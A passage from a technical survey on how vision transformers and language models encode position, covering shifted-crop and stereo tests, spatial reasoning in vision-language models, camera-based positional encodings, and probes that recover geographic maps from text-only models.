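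Each crop contains a strip of picture that the other lacks, and attention mixes that strip into the vectors of the shared patches. A loss of similarity therefore need not come from mismatched positions, although Shi and colleagues argue that it must because the shared pixels are identical. The extra strip matters most for relative and rotary encodings, because two patches in the overlap have the same offset from each other in both crops. Swin also restricts attention to fixed windows, so a shifted crop groups the same patches differently.

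Matching the positions partly separates these causes. It restored most of the similarity in DINOv3 and much of it in CLIP, but very little in DINOv2, and it lowered the similarity in SigLIP2. Shi and colleagues' claim that it helped every model is therefore too strong. In DINOv2, most of the loss probably has another cause, such as the differing strips.

### Matching a stereo pair

A stereo pair shows one scene from two cameras placed side by side. Each point appears in a slightly different column in the two pictures. This difference, called disparity, is larger for nearer points. Shi and colleagues compared each patch in the left picture with those in the same row of the right picture, and estimated the disparity as an average weighted by similarity. They used 370 pairs, scaled to 448 by 448 pixels, and ran the test with the position encodings intact, set to zero, shuffled separately for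 each picture, and shuffled identically for both. The table gives the average error in pixels.

| Encoder | Intact | Zeroed | Shuffled separately | Shuffled alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (absolute) | 11.4 | 24.2 | 63.9 | 8.4 |
| DINOv2 (absolute) | 12.6 | 38.1 | 65.3 | 9.9 |
| Data2Vec (relative) | 17.6 | 39.6 | 62.9 | 29.0 |
| DINOv3 (rotary) | 11.7 | 51.9 | 60.5 | 60.4 |

Zeroing the position encoding removes much of what distinguishes one patch from another. In DeiT, which also uses an absolute position encoding, the similarity of diagonal neighbours rose from 0.78 to 0.999 without it, leaving little difference between them for matching to use.

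Shuffling the position encodings the same way in both pictures gives every patch a wrong position, but the same one in each picture. The matching error was then lower than with correct positions, both for DINO and for all seven encoders with absolute encodings. The matching therefore only needed the two pictures to agree on positions, even if those positions didn't reflect the pictures' layout.

This result also reveals a weakness of the test. Most disparities in these pairs are smaller than one patch, so the correct match is usually at or next to the same place in the other picture. An encoder would therefore do well even if its vectors held only a unique label for each place and nothing about the scene. Shuffled encodings may even work better than the originals, because the original encodings of neighbouring places are similar, which makes the match less precise. The experiment is good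 evidence that absolute encodings leave a strong position label in each patch's vector, but it provides little evidence about matching points that move by several patches.

Rotary encoding leaves no such label because it changes only which patches attend to which. Shuffling destroys that pattern in both pictures, whether or not they are shuffled the same way, which explains why DINOv3 failed equally in both cases.

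### The limits of damage tests

Networks are not trained with zeroed or shuffled positions. A large error after such a change shows that the trained network depended on its encoding. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that a network trained with a different encoding would fail. It also does not show what the network used the encoding for, because scrambling positions disrupts everything that depends on them at once.

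VGGT, a network that reconstructs scenes from several pictures, shows that training can overcome mismatched positions. It computes features for each picture with a DINOv2 encoder and passes them through 24 further layers that process all the pictures together. When Shi and colleagues gave it the shifted crops, the similarity of shared patches fell to its lowest around layers 6 to 10, then rose to almost 1 at every shift. They also trained a small network, called a probe, to predict each patch's row and column from its vector, and it was almost always right from layer 13 onwards.

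Shi and colleagues suggest that VGGT infers a common coordinate system for all the pictures, but their two measurements don't settle whether it does. If the vectors of a shared patch are nearly identical although its column numbers differ by three, the column number can occupy only a small part of the vector. High similarity alone therefore doesn't show that the network has replaced the separate coordinates with common ones.

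### Defining left, on and in

Many systems that answer questions about pictures are vision-language models. A vision encoder turns the picture into patch vectors, a small network called a projector converts them into the format of text tokens, and a language model processes them together with the question. Both the encoder and the language model receive information about position. An error about left and right can come from the position signal in either part, or from the language model misusing a correct signal.

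Testing such answers requires relations with fixed meanings. Wen, Jayaraman and Gao (2024), in *Can Transformers Capture Spatial Relations Between Objects?*, found that the labels of an earlier data set, SpatialSense, mixed several meanings. One label placed a bass to the left of a man, which was true from the man's viewpoint but false from the camera's. "On" covered both books on a shelf and a cup on a table. "Boy in snow" counted as correct because people describe the scene that way.

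Wen and colleagues defined nine relations and relabelled 7,254 examples. Under their definition of "in", the object "must at least semi-enclose the subject", which excludes a boy in the snow. Earlier vision systems had not beaten a baseline given only the coordinates of the boxes around the two objects, but a transformer that processed the whole picture together with cut-outs of both objects clearly beat it.

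### Attention on the wrong part of the picture

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, attributed poor spatial reasoning to the language model's attention. They studied LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on What'sUp, a benchmark that includes photographs of the same two objects in controlled arrangements. The 576 image tokens made up about 90% of the input but received about 10% of the attention when the model produced its answer. Raising attention to all image tokens equally did not improve accuracy, so they examined which parts of the image the model attended to.

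They used an object detector to draw boxes around the relevant objects and measured how well attention overlapped with them. In layer 17, a randomly chosen correct answer had more overlap than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. In the first layer the figure was 52%, hardly better than chance.

Their repair, AdaptVis, needs no training. For the last token of the prompt, it multiplies the attention scores of all image tokens by a number $\alpha$ before the softmax:

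$$s_j \;\to\; \alpha\, s_j \quad\text{for every image token } j$$

An $\alpha$ above 1 concentrates attention on the patches that already score highest, and an $\alpha$ below 1 spreads it out. AdaptVis sharpens attention when the model gives its answer a high probability and spreads it when the probability is low. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | With AdaptVis | LLaVA-1.6 | With AdaptVis |
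|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled photographs, set A | 60.3 | 84.9 | 48.2 | 98.2 |
| Controlled photographs, set B | 73.1 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 73.4 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO), two objects | 58.2 | 59.9 | 41.8 | 47.7 |
| VSR, statements about photographs | 62.4 | 65.0 | 58.8 | 62.7 |

The large gains occur only on the controlled photographs. On set A, a single fixed $\alpha$ raised LLaVA-1.6 to 97.0%, so the confidence rule added little, although it provided most of the gain for LLaVA-1.5. Chen and colleagues tuned the settings on validation examples for each test and found that the best values varied with the data and the prompt. Because the scores of text tokens stay the same, $\alpha$ changes how much attention the picture receives as well as where in the picture it goes, so the gains don't show the effect of redirecting attention alone.

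A model can also attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) examines 55 cases in which a model chose the right relation from two options but a wrong one when the prompt offered a third. The attention maps for the two prompts were nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.978, and both centred on the two objects. The cases were selected for this error, so they don't show how common it is. In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that removing the attention heads specialised for spatial functions lowered accuracy, and strengthening them raised it.

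### Oversized image vectors

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, concluded that LLaVA-1.5 treats a picture largely as an unordered bag of tokens, and blamed the size of the image vectors. When they shuffled the image tokens before passing them to the language model, accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by only 0.2 to 2.7 points. When they retrained the model with a single image token in place of 576, the largest loss was 8.5 points. They also concluded that the benchmarks may not require much spatial information.

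They measured lengths of roughly 10 to 1,000 for the image vectors and 0.3 to 1 for the text vectors. They argue that long vectors produce very large attention scores, and that the model learns to suppress these scores, which also removes the effect of rotary encoding. The first step is doubtful, because LLaVA-1.5's language model rescales each vector to a standard length before computing queries and keys. A more plausible explanation is that each layer adds its result to the token's vector, and adding a small update to a very long vector hardly changes it.

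Qi and colleagues retrained the model with image vectors of the same length as text vectors. They tested it on simple drawings of coloured shapes, in which the layout is the only clue to position. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.3%, and to 64.8% when they also passed on features from the encoder's intermediate layers, which preserve more local detail. Even this version scored only 41% to 51% on questions about the position of one shape relative to another, against 80% to 88% on questions about a place in the picture. Gains on the standard benchmarks were between 0 and 3.3 points.

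### Mirroring the column numbers

The shuffling result has another explanation. If the encoder has already written each patch's location into its vector, the language model can recover the location whatever the order of the tokens. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*. They left every pixel in place but mirrored the column numbers in the encoder, so that column $w$ became $W-1-w$ in a picture $W$ patches wide. They then compared the model's answer with its answer when they flipped the picture itself.

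On 383 left-right questions, mirroring the column numbers produced the flipped-picture answer 93.2% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.6% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% in InternVL3-2B. The models' original answers matched the flipped-picture answer only 6% to 20% of the time. When Cui and colleagues removed all column information from the encoder, accuracy dropped to 48% to 50%, about chance.

When a question has only two options, any disturbance that changes the answer produces the opposite one, so Cui and colleagues also rearranged the columns in other ways. Random rearrangements that kept the left-right order of the two objects still changed many answers, and those that reversed it changed 19 to 31 percentage points more. Moving all the columns by half the picture's width changed about 80%. The effect of mirroring is therefore partly directional and partly general disruption. On What'sUp, which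 has four options, mirroring changed nearly every left-right answer, and 72% to 95% of the answers went to the opposite side instead of "on" or "under".

Mirroring also lowered accuracy at counting objects by 16 to 18 points in the two Qwen2.5-VL models and left them unable to read a printed word correctly. The measured effects on left and right came through the encoder's late, picture-wide attention. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring only the four layers in which every patch attends to the whole picture had the same effect as mirroring all 32, and mirroring the last layer alone produced about three quarters of that effect.

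Above-below answers depend less on the encoder's position signal than left-right answers do. Mirroring the row numbers changed 51% to 70% of the above-below answers that had been right for both the original and the flipped picture, compared with 83% to 95% for left and right. Pictures contain other clues to the vertical direction, such as which object supports the other, and a model can also guess from which objects usually lie on top of others.

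Most of the remaining errors seem to arise after position information has entered the model. Cui and colleagues swapped the two objects in a question, which reversed the correct answer, but in 64% to 93% of the cases a model had got wrong, it gave the same answer again. The model may have failed to connect the relation to the right object, ignored the reference object, or misplaced one of the two. Cui and colleagues also swapped parts between Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SpatialLadder, a version of it with extra spatial training. SpatialLadder's language model kept the full gain when combined with Qwen's original encoder, but the reverse combination did worse than the original Qwen model.

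*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* also traces most of the spatial information to the vision encoder and finds it spread over all image tokens, including the background. Strengthening this signal improved answers about natural images, so the signal can be too weak as well as badly used.

### Rotary encodings in the language model

In the same experiments, the language model's own position signals contributed almost nothing to answers about left and right. Mirroring the column numbers in those signals changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been right for both versions of the picture. This is a weak test for Qwen2.5-VL, because its multimodal rotary encoding barely distinguishes one column from another. The encoding has a separate width coordinate but gives it the slowest rotations, at most 0.000178 radians per column. Across a picture 36 tokens wide,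 the first and last columns differ by about 0.006 radians, a third of a degree.

InternVL3 provides a stronger test. Its language model uses one-dimensional rotary encoding at all rotation speeds. Mirroring the columns changed the angles by 0.32 radians on average but altered only 2.5% of the answers in InternVL3-2B, and reversing the order of the image tokens had just as little effect. However, when the encoder's column signal was removed, changing the positions in the language model flipped some of the few answers that were still right, so the language model is somewhat sensitive to them.

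These results limit how much a better rotary encoding in the language model can help with a question about two objects in one picture. Cui and colleagues report that when other researchers retrained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with and without a two-dimensional rotary encoding, the encoding helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others. Positions in the language model matter more when the encoder processes parts of the input separately, because the encoder then cannot supply the order of those parts. When Cui and colleagues split each picture into two tiles, without an overview image, InternVL3-2B's accuracy on left and right fell from 73.1% to 66.7%. Swapping the tiles lowered it to 63.0%.

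### Encodings built from camera geometry

Separate photographs of a scene pose the same problem in three dimensions. A patch's row and column locate it only within its own picture, so relating it to a patch in another picture requires knowing where each camera was. One solution attaches to every pixel the position and direction of the ray along which its light reached the camera. These numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of origin, so moving the origin changes every input even though the scene is the same.

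Relative camera encodings remove this dependence in much the same way that rotary encoding does for text. A 4 by 4 matrix $T_i$ describes the position and orientation of the camera that took picture $i$. CaPE, one such encoding, uses these matrices to transform queries and keys so that the score becomes

$$q^\top\, T_i\,T_j^{-1}\,k$$

for a query from picture $i$ and a key from picture $j$, with the matrices repeated along the length of the vectors. Choosing a new origin multiplies both $T_i$ and $T_j$ on the right by the same matrix $G$, which cancels: $T_iG\,(T_jG)^{-1}=T_iT_j^{-1}$. GTA, another encoding of this kind, also applies the transformation to the values and uses ordinary rotary encoding for rows and columns within each picture.

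PRoPE, the method in *Cameras as Relative Positional Encoding* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025), also encodes the camera's lens settings. It replaces $T_i$ with $P_i=K_iT_i$, where the matrix $K_i$ holds the focal length and related settings. For two patches from the same picture, $P_iP_i^{-1}$ is the identity, so only the rotary part remains.

The comparison of the encodings used networks that receive two photographs of a scene and have to draw it from a third viewpoint. Scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where an increase of 3 decibels means about half the squared error.

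| Camera information | Same lens throughout a scene | Zoom varies within a scene |
|---|---|---|
| Rays attached to pixels (Plücker form) | 20.5 | 19.9 |
| CaPE | 21.1 | 15.9 |
| GTA | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| PRoPE | 22.8 | 21.4 |

With a single lens, PRoPE's squared error was about 40% lower than that of the attached rays. With varying zoom, CaPE and GTA did far worse than the rays, because neither contains information about the lens. The results also depend on the data. On Objaverse, a set of computer-generated objects seen through one lens, CaPE did worse than the rays, while GTA and PRoPE tied for first.

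PRoPE also did best in conditions that did not occur in training. Li and colleagues trained on two input views and tested on up to 16, and they tested focal lengths up to five times those in training. Adding the ray directions relative to each camera improved results on familiar lenses but worsened them on unfamiliar ones.

In another task, the network received several photographs with their camera positions and had to find the one position that was false. With five photographs, accuracy was 69.1% for attached rays and 86.1% for PRoPE combined with camera-relative rays. With 17 photographs, it was 74.6% and 94.3%. Adding PRoPE to UniMatch, an existing network that estimates depth from two views, reduced its average relative error on three data sets by 11% to 25%.

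When Li and colleagues trained the drawing network with about 100 times the computation, PRoPE's lead over the rays shrank from 2.3 decibels to 0.9. A larger network can apparently learn part of the camera geometry that PRoPE would otherwise supply.

*RayRoPE* (2026) notes that CaPE has no equivalent of rotary encoding's range of speeds, which limits its ability to represent fine detail. Li and colleagues note that several speeds are hard to add to PRoPE too, because the result of combining camera transformations depends on their order. *DPPE* (2026) examines whether queries and keys should use the same encoding as values and outputs, as they do in PRoPE. All the encodings in this family require the camera's position as an input, which a vision-language model usually doesn't have when answering a question about a few photographs.

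## Maps found inside models trained on text

Meta trained its Llama-2 language models on text alone. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) could still estimate the latitude and longitude of cities, lakes and buildings from the models' internal activations with a simple formula, as they report in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*.

Testing whether a model can learn a map from text alone requires a model that has seen no images. Llama-2 and the other language models below meet this condition. Most current frontier models do not, because their developers also train them on pictures, and a map inside one of them might come from a photographed atlas. Text can still contain coordinates, however. Gurnee and Tegmark chose world places that have articles in English Wikipedia, which usually give the coordinates, so Llama-2's training text may well have contained many of the coordinates they looked for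 inside the model.

### From activations to coordinates

A probe is a simple function that researchers fit to a model's activations in order to predict some quantity, without changing the model. Gurnee and Tegmark used the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. They ran each name through the model and recorded the vector of its last token at every layer. For $n$ places this gives a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is 4,096 in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. A second matrix $Y$ holds the true latitudes and longitudes. The probe is a matrix $W$ of weights, with one column for latitude and one for longitude:

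$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\;\|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2=(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions $AW$. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Statisticians call this ridge regression. Gurnee and Tegmark picked the $\lambda$ that worked best when they predicted each training place from all the others, and then scored the probe on places that they had kept out of the fitting. The score is

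$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(y-\hat y)^2}{\sum(y-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ the average. An $R^2$ of 0.91 means that the remaining squared error is 9% of the original spread, so a typical miss is about 0.3 standard deviations. At 0.36, a typical miss is 0.8 standard deviations, little better than always guessing the average.

| Llama-2 model | World | United States | New York City |
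|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 13 billion | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 70 billion | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

These scores come from a layer 60% of the way through each model. Scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A small neural network did hardly better than the linear probe (0.93 against 0.91 for the world in the largest model) and did worse on New York. Putting a question about the place's coordinates before its name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens there lowered the score noticeably.

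Larger models did better throughout, though part of the gain may come from the probe, since longer vectors give it more weights to fit. Llama-2 also did much better than Pythia, another family of text models. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to the amount of training text (2 trillion tokens against 300 billion).

### Adding up countries

A high score need not mean that the model has a map. Suppose that the vector for "Lyon" contains a feature meaning "in France", and that every other country has a feature of its own. A probe could then predict latitude as

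$$\hat y=\sum_c (\text{latitude of the centre of } c)\times[\text{the place is in } c]$$

Putting every place at the centre of its country is enough for a high $R^2$ on a world map. The model would then encode only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from the coordinates used to fit it. About a quarter of the world place names also included a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

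They raised this objection and tested it by fitting probes with one whole country left out at a time. They measured proximity error, which for each place is the share of places whose predicted positions lie closer to that place's true position than its own prediction does. Guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the error was 0.071 when the probe's training data included the country's other places and 0.164 when it left the country out.

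An error of 0.164 is too low for a model that has only separate, unrelated country features. With only those, a probe fitted without France would have learned nothing about "in France" and would have placed every French town in much the same spot. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe must learn to convert into degrees. They conceded that broader features such as "in Europe" could produce the same result, because a probe can learn those from Spain and Germany and apply them to France.

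Larger models did not do consistently better on this test. With the country left out, the error was 0.170 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 0.156 for 13 billion and 0.164 for 70 billion. If models built steadily better maps as they grew, they should improve on this test as well as on $R^2$.

### The same probe on word vectors

Static word vectors are much simpler than a transformer, but they already contain a good deal of geographic information. Each word has one fixed list of numbers, calculated from the words that occur near it in a large body of text, and no network processes the place name. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) represented each of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places by averaging the vectors of the words in its name, then fitted the same kind of probe with the same training and test places. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, depending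 on the set of vectors, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2.

To find where the transformer's lead came from, Barenholtz then subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates of its places and correlated what was left. A probe that had identified only the country would score 0. All the representations scored poorly, including Llama-2's, so its lead came mostly from assigning places to the right country. Part of that lead comes from working out which place a name refers to. Static vectors with one entry per Wikipedia article, which gave two towns with the same name different vectors, matched a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

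This is a serious objection to inferring a map from a high $R^2$, but it doesn't prove that the model has no map. Accurate word associations might amount to a map, and a probe cannot distinguish the two. The results on a single country also suggest finer detail than the world probe detects. Llama-2's $R^2$ of 0.86 on the United States can't come from identifying the country, although identifying the state could account for much of it. Leaving out a whole state raised the proximity error from 0.121 to 0.188. Barenholtz did not analyse places within the United States.

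### A globe instead of an atlas

Latitude and longitude are awkward targets for a linear probe. Fiji lies at about 178° east and Samoa at about 172° west, so they are 10 degrees apart on the Earth but 350 apart as numbers. In a LessWrong post, jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, avoided this by predicting a point on a sphere. A place at latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\theta$ has the coordinates

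$$(\cos\varphi\cos\theta,\;\cos\varphi\sin\theta,\;\sin\varphi)$$

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, predicted positions were on average 535 miles from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth. This is roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

The probe doesn't show that the model uses a globe. The probe's labels were points on a sphere, and a weighted sum of country features can put each country at its point on a sphere as easily as on a flat map. The choice of places also favoured this country-based explanation, because jacob_drori first removed about 7,000 places whose country the model had named wrongly.

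### Decodable but not used

Even if a model contains a genuine map, it might not use the map to produce its answers. A probe finds a direction along which activations vary with latitude, but later layers may not use that direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two standard checks. One gives words random labels and tests whether the probe can fit those too, which would mean that it memorises words. The other removes the direction from the activations and tests whether the model's behaviour changes.

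The way researchers fit a probe affects whether it finds a direction that the model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked this out for ridge regression. For each principal direction of the activations (the independent axes along which they vary), the probe's weight is

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and cov is their covariance with the target. Take a direction that really carries the quantity, with variance 4 and covariance 1, and a nearly constant one with variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.0001. Without a penalty the weights are 0.25 and 1, so the probe points mainly along the meaningless direction. With $\lambda/n=1$ they are 0.2 and 0.0001.

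Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B, since an earlier study had shown that a direction for birth years affects that model's answers. They took the vector for a person born in one decade, replaced its component along the probe's direction with that of someone born in another, and checked whether the predicted decade changed. The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction changed nothing. Swapping along the direction of a probe with a well-chosen penalty roughly halved the error, almost as much as swapping along a direction chosen for its effect on the output. They scored the fit on the same 8,000 people they had used for fitting, which favours the unpenalised probe, but they found the same pattern in a toy transformer for which they had listed every possible input. Gurnee and Tegmark used a penalty, but chose it for prediction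 rather than for its effect on the model.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) also raise a more general doubt about linear probes in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They showed that a linear probe can recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from a wide enough network with random weights, with an $R^2$ near 1 at a width of about 100. When they instead predicted the activations from the coordinates, the two coordinates explained nearly all the variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in the random one. Pretrained vision models fell in between.

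Random layers can preserve an object's position in a picture because the picture already contains it, but the word "Lyon" doesn't contain a latitude, apart from what the spelling suggests. A probe that works on unseen places must therefore rely on something the model learned in training. As with pictures, it still matters how much of the vector the map takes up. Without fitting a probe, *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) compared distances between countries in the activations of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, with distances on the Earth. The average rank correlation was about 0.2, so most of what separates two countries in the model's vectors is not geography.

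### Editing a city's location

To test whether GPT-Neo uses its location information, Chen and colleagues gave it a place name followed by "is located in the country of" and had it complete the sentence. In layer 12, they changed the vector of the name's last token in small steps that moved the probe's prediction closer to the true position, then ran the remaining layers as usual. After 80 steps, accuracy had risen by 0.18 percentage points. When they moved the prediction away from the true position instead, accuracy fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

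Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the model was already close to its best performance. But nothing limits how far the harmful edit moves the vector, so the result may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. The model would then fail whether or not the direction had to do with geography. In a related test, random noise left accuracy unchanged. This makes it less likely that the model is simply fragile but doesn't rule it out, because noise is not aimed at directions that affect the model's output.

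In a more telling experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to name the country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then edited the vector for Tokyo so that the probe placed it in Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. The scores moved in the directions expected from a map, but not enough to change the answer.

Editing a language model's internal vectors can change the values it states. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied six properties in Llama 2 13B, including latitude and longitude. They used the vectors to predict the value the model gave when asked, rather than the true value, and reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.79 for every property except elevation. Two to six dimensions out of 5,120 held nearly all of this information. When they shifted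 the vectors along a direction for birth years, the model said that Karl Popper, born in 1902, was born in 1929, then 1957, then 1968. Such edits move the answers in the right order, but the scale can be badly wrong. In one case, the model's answer for the population of the German town of Zittau rose from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons in Llama-2 whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. When they set one of these neurons to zero in the 7B model, predictions worsened most on phrases such as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", where the next word was "Europe". Setting another to zero worsened predictions most in descriptions of climate. They listed only the ten worst-affected passages for each neuron, which doesn't show how much the neuron affects predictions elsewhere.

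All these edits were tested on one answer at a time. Moving a city on a real map would also change its neighbours, its climate and its distance from everywhere else. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) came closer to testing this, using models trained from scratch on seven kinds of geometric task about 5,075 cities. Models trained on several tasks formed similar maps, even when they had no task in common. Park then taught the models new cities through further training on particular tasks. Some of these tasks interfered with fitting the new cities into the existing map, so a model with a consistent map can still fail to add a city to it.

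### "Above" and "below"

The other kind of spatial information in a language model is about a scene described in the prompt, which the model can't have memorised. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table", covering 61 objects and six relations. A linear probe on the sentence's last word identified the relation with 100% accuracy, even for objects that were not in the probe's training data.

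But the sentence contains the relation word, so a probe that finds "above" in the activations may only be detecting that the word came earlier. A text search would also score 100%. Tehenan and colleagues also report that the vectors of the first object form clusters by relation. In their sentences, the first object comes before the relation word, and a causal mask prevents information from flowing backwards, so those vectors must come from later in the text, where the word is available.

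Their stronger claim is about geometry. If the model has a spatial layout, its direction for "above" should be exactly opposite to its direction for "below". The table gives each pair's angular deviation from exactly opposite.

| Pair | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 24, three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above, below | 58° | 67° | 63° | 12° |
| left, right | 35° | 15° | 15° | 5° |
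| in front, behind | 83° | 86° | 84° | 6° |

Tehenan and colleagues describe each direction as roughly the average vector for one relation minus the average for the rest. If the six relations were unrelated categories, all equally different from one another, any two of these directions would be 78° short of opposite. By that standard, left and right are clearly opposites, above and below are partly so, and in front and behind are not.

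The near-perfect angles in the last column appear only after projecting the six directions onto the three dimensions in which they vary most. The directions add up to zero by definition, so they span at most five dimensions. Three of these hold the differences within the pairs, and two hold what the members of a pair have in common. Dropping the last two makes every pair exactly opposite, whatever the categories mean. The projection does show that the differences within pairs are larger than what the members have in common, but this is a much weaker finding than a three-dimensional space inside the model.

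Tehenan and colleagues also added these directions to the model's activations just before it answered, and counted a success when the answer contained the intended relation word. This worked in all 100 cases each for above, below and left, in 79 for right, in 62 for in front and in 5 for behind. Their suggestion that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens doesn't fit the results, since "behind" is one word and did worst, while "to the left of" always worked. Steering this late may just make one word more likely, without changing any internal representation of where the objects are.

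### Layouts that the model has to assemble

A better test separates the objects from the words that relate them. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) described objects on a two-dimensional grid, stating the relations between neighbours in random order. Each relation could be stated either way round, so "the ball is left of the plane" might become "the plane is right of the ball". Each prompt ended by listing the objects in a fixed order, and the probe used only the vectors of those final names. The probe therefore had to recover which objects were related and in which direction, which it could not do just by detecting the word "left" in the text.

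The probe maps each object's vector $h_i$ into a smaller space with a matrix $B$ and computes the differences $\delta_{ij}=B(h_i-h_j)$. The length of $\delta_{ij}$ should reflect how many links separate the two objects, and its direction should match that of a learned vector for the relation, such as "left of". In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values on new layouts was about 0.8 for distance and about 0.5 to 0.7 for relation type. These figures cover spatial layouts and four other kinds of structure, such as family trees. Both correlations were near zero in an untrained copy of the network.

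The code carried over to new wordings with a modest loss and to new object names with a larger one. Its accuracy rose with model size in the Pythia family and fell as the number of objects grew. Adding the relation arrows to the activations changed how likely the model was to answer correctly. This is much better evidence of an assembled layout than a probe on a single sentence, but the prompt had stated every relation on which the types were scored, so the model had to attach relations to objects but not work out new ones. The spatial directions also overlapped strongly with those for statements such as "x is greater than z", while most other pairs of domains hardly overlapped, so the probe may be partly reading a general code for order.

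An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, asked models for spatial relations that the text did not state. In one task, the prompt placed each new object relative to an earlier one, and the model had to relate the last object to the first without writing out any steps. A second task gave a starting direction and a list of turns, and a third gave a starting position and a list of moves. Probes of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B reached a best $R^2$ of 0.38 for the relative position and 0.46 for the final coordinates. Both scores peaked in the later middle layers of the instruction-tuned models and dropped towards the output. When An and colleagues replaced the activations in these layers with those for a different position, the model's answers shifted towards that position.

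The two models had similar probe scores but very different accuracy on the questions. In English, Qwen's instruction-tuned version got 49% of the relation questions and 62% of the movement questions right. Llama got at most 4% right on any task, far below chance for multiple-choice questions, so it probably failed to use the answer format. A probe can therefore find spatial information in a model even when the model's answers don't reflect it.

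The probes could not recover the direction faced after a series of turns, with $R^2$ about zero in every model and language. Qwen's accuracy was 23% to 28%, no better than guessing among four directions. An and colleagues also report that removing the most spatial features lowered accuracy on this task by 29%, which is hard to interpret when accuracy was already at chance. A linear probe could miss a heading that the model stores in a nonlinear form, but a model that stored the heading should have answered more accurately. The calculation is also not too deep for these models, since they only need to count the turns, as in the walk on the plane, with each turn around counted as two right turns.

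## How text can teach a map

Probes recover coordinates from models trained only on text, and Wikipedia may have supplied many of those coordinates directly. But text would contain information about distance even without written coordinates, because writers tend to mention neighbouring places together. Under simple assumptions, one can calculate the map this habit produces. However, a network can encode where places are without being able to find a route between them.

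### Cities mentioned together

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They used 50 large US cities and samples of three newspapers from 1994 to 1996, each of three to five million words. Counting shared paragraphs doesn't work well with so little text, because two cities such as Memphis and Nashville may never appear in the same one. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore used latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of words against paragraphs until each word has 300 numbers. Two cities get similar numbers if they occur among similar words, even if no paragraph names both. Multidimensional scaling then arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together.

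The result correlated with the true map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The layouts were rough, since even the best accounts for only about 28% of the variation in position. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which could group cities by state without reflecting any finer geography. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore counted how often two city names appeared within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text, and got a correlation of 0.32. Twenty-eight students from Memphis who marked the cities on a sheet with only two axes scored 0.56 on the same measure.

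Barenholtz cites a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues in which the early transformers BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of cities no better than word2vec's static word vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the study covered only small models and a few hundred cities.

### From co-occurrence to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why a map should appear at all. They worked with fixed word vectors, since mathematicians can calculate what training does to them. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. The calculation starts from a table with one row and one column per word:

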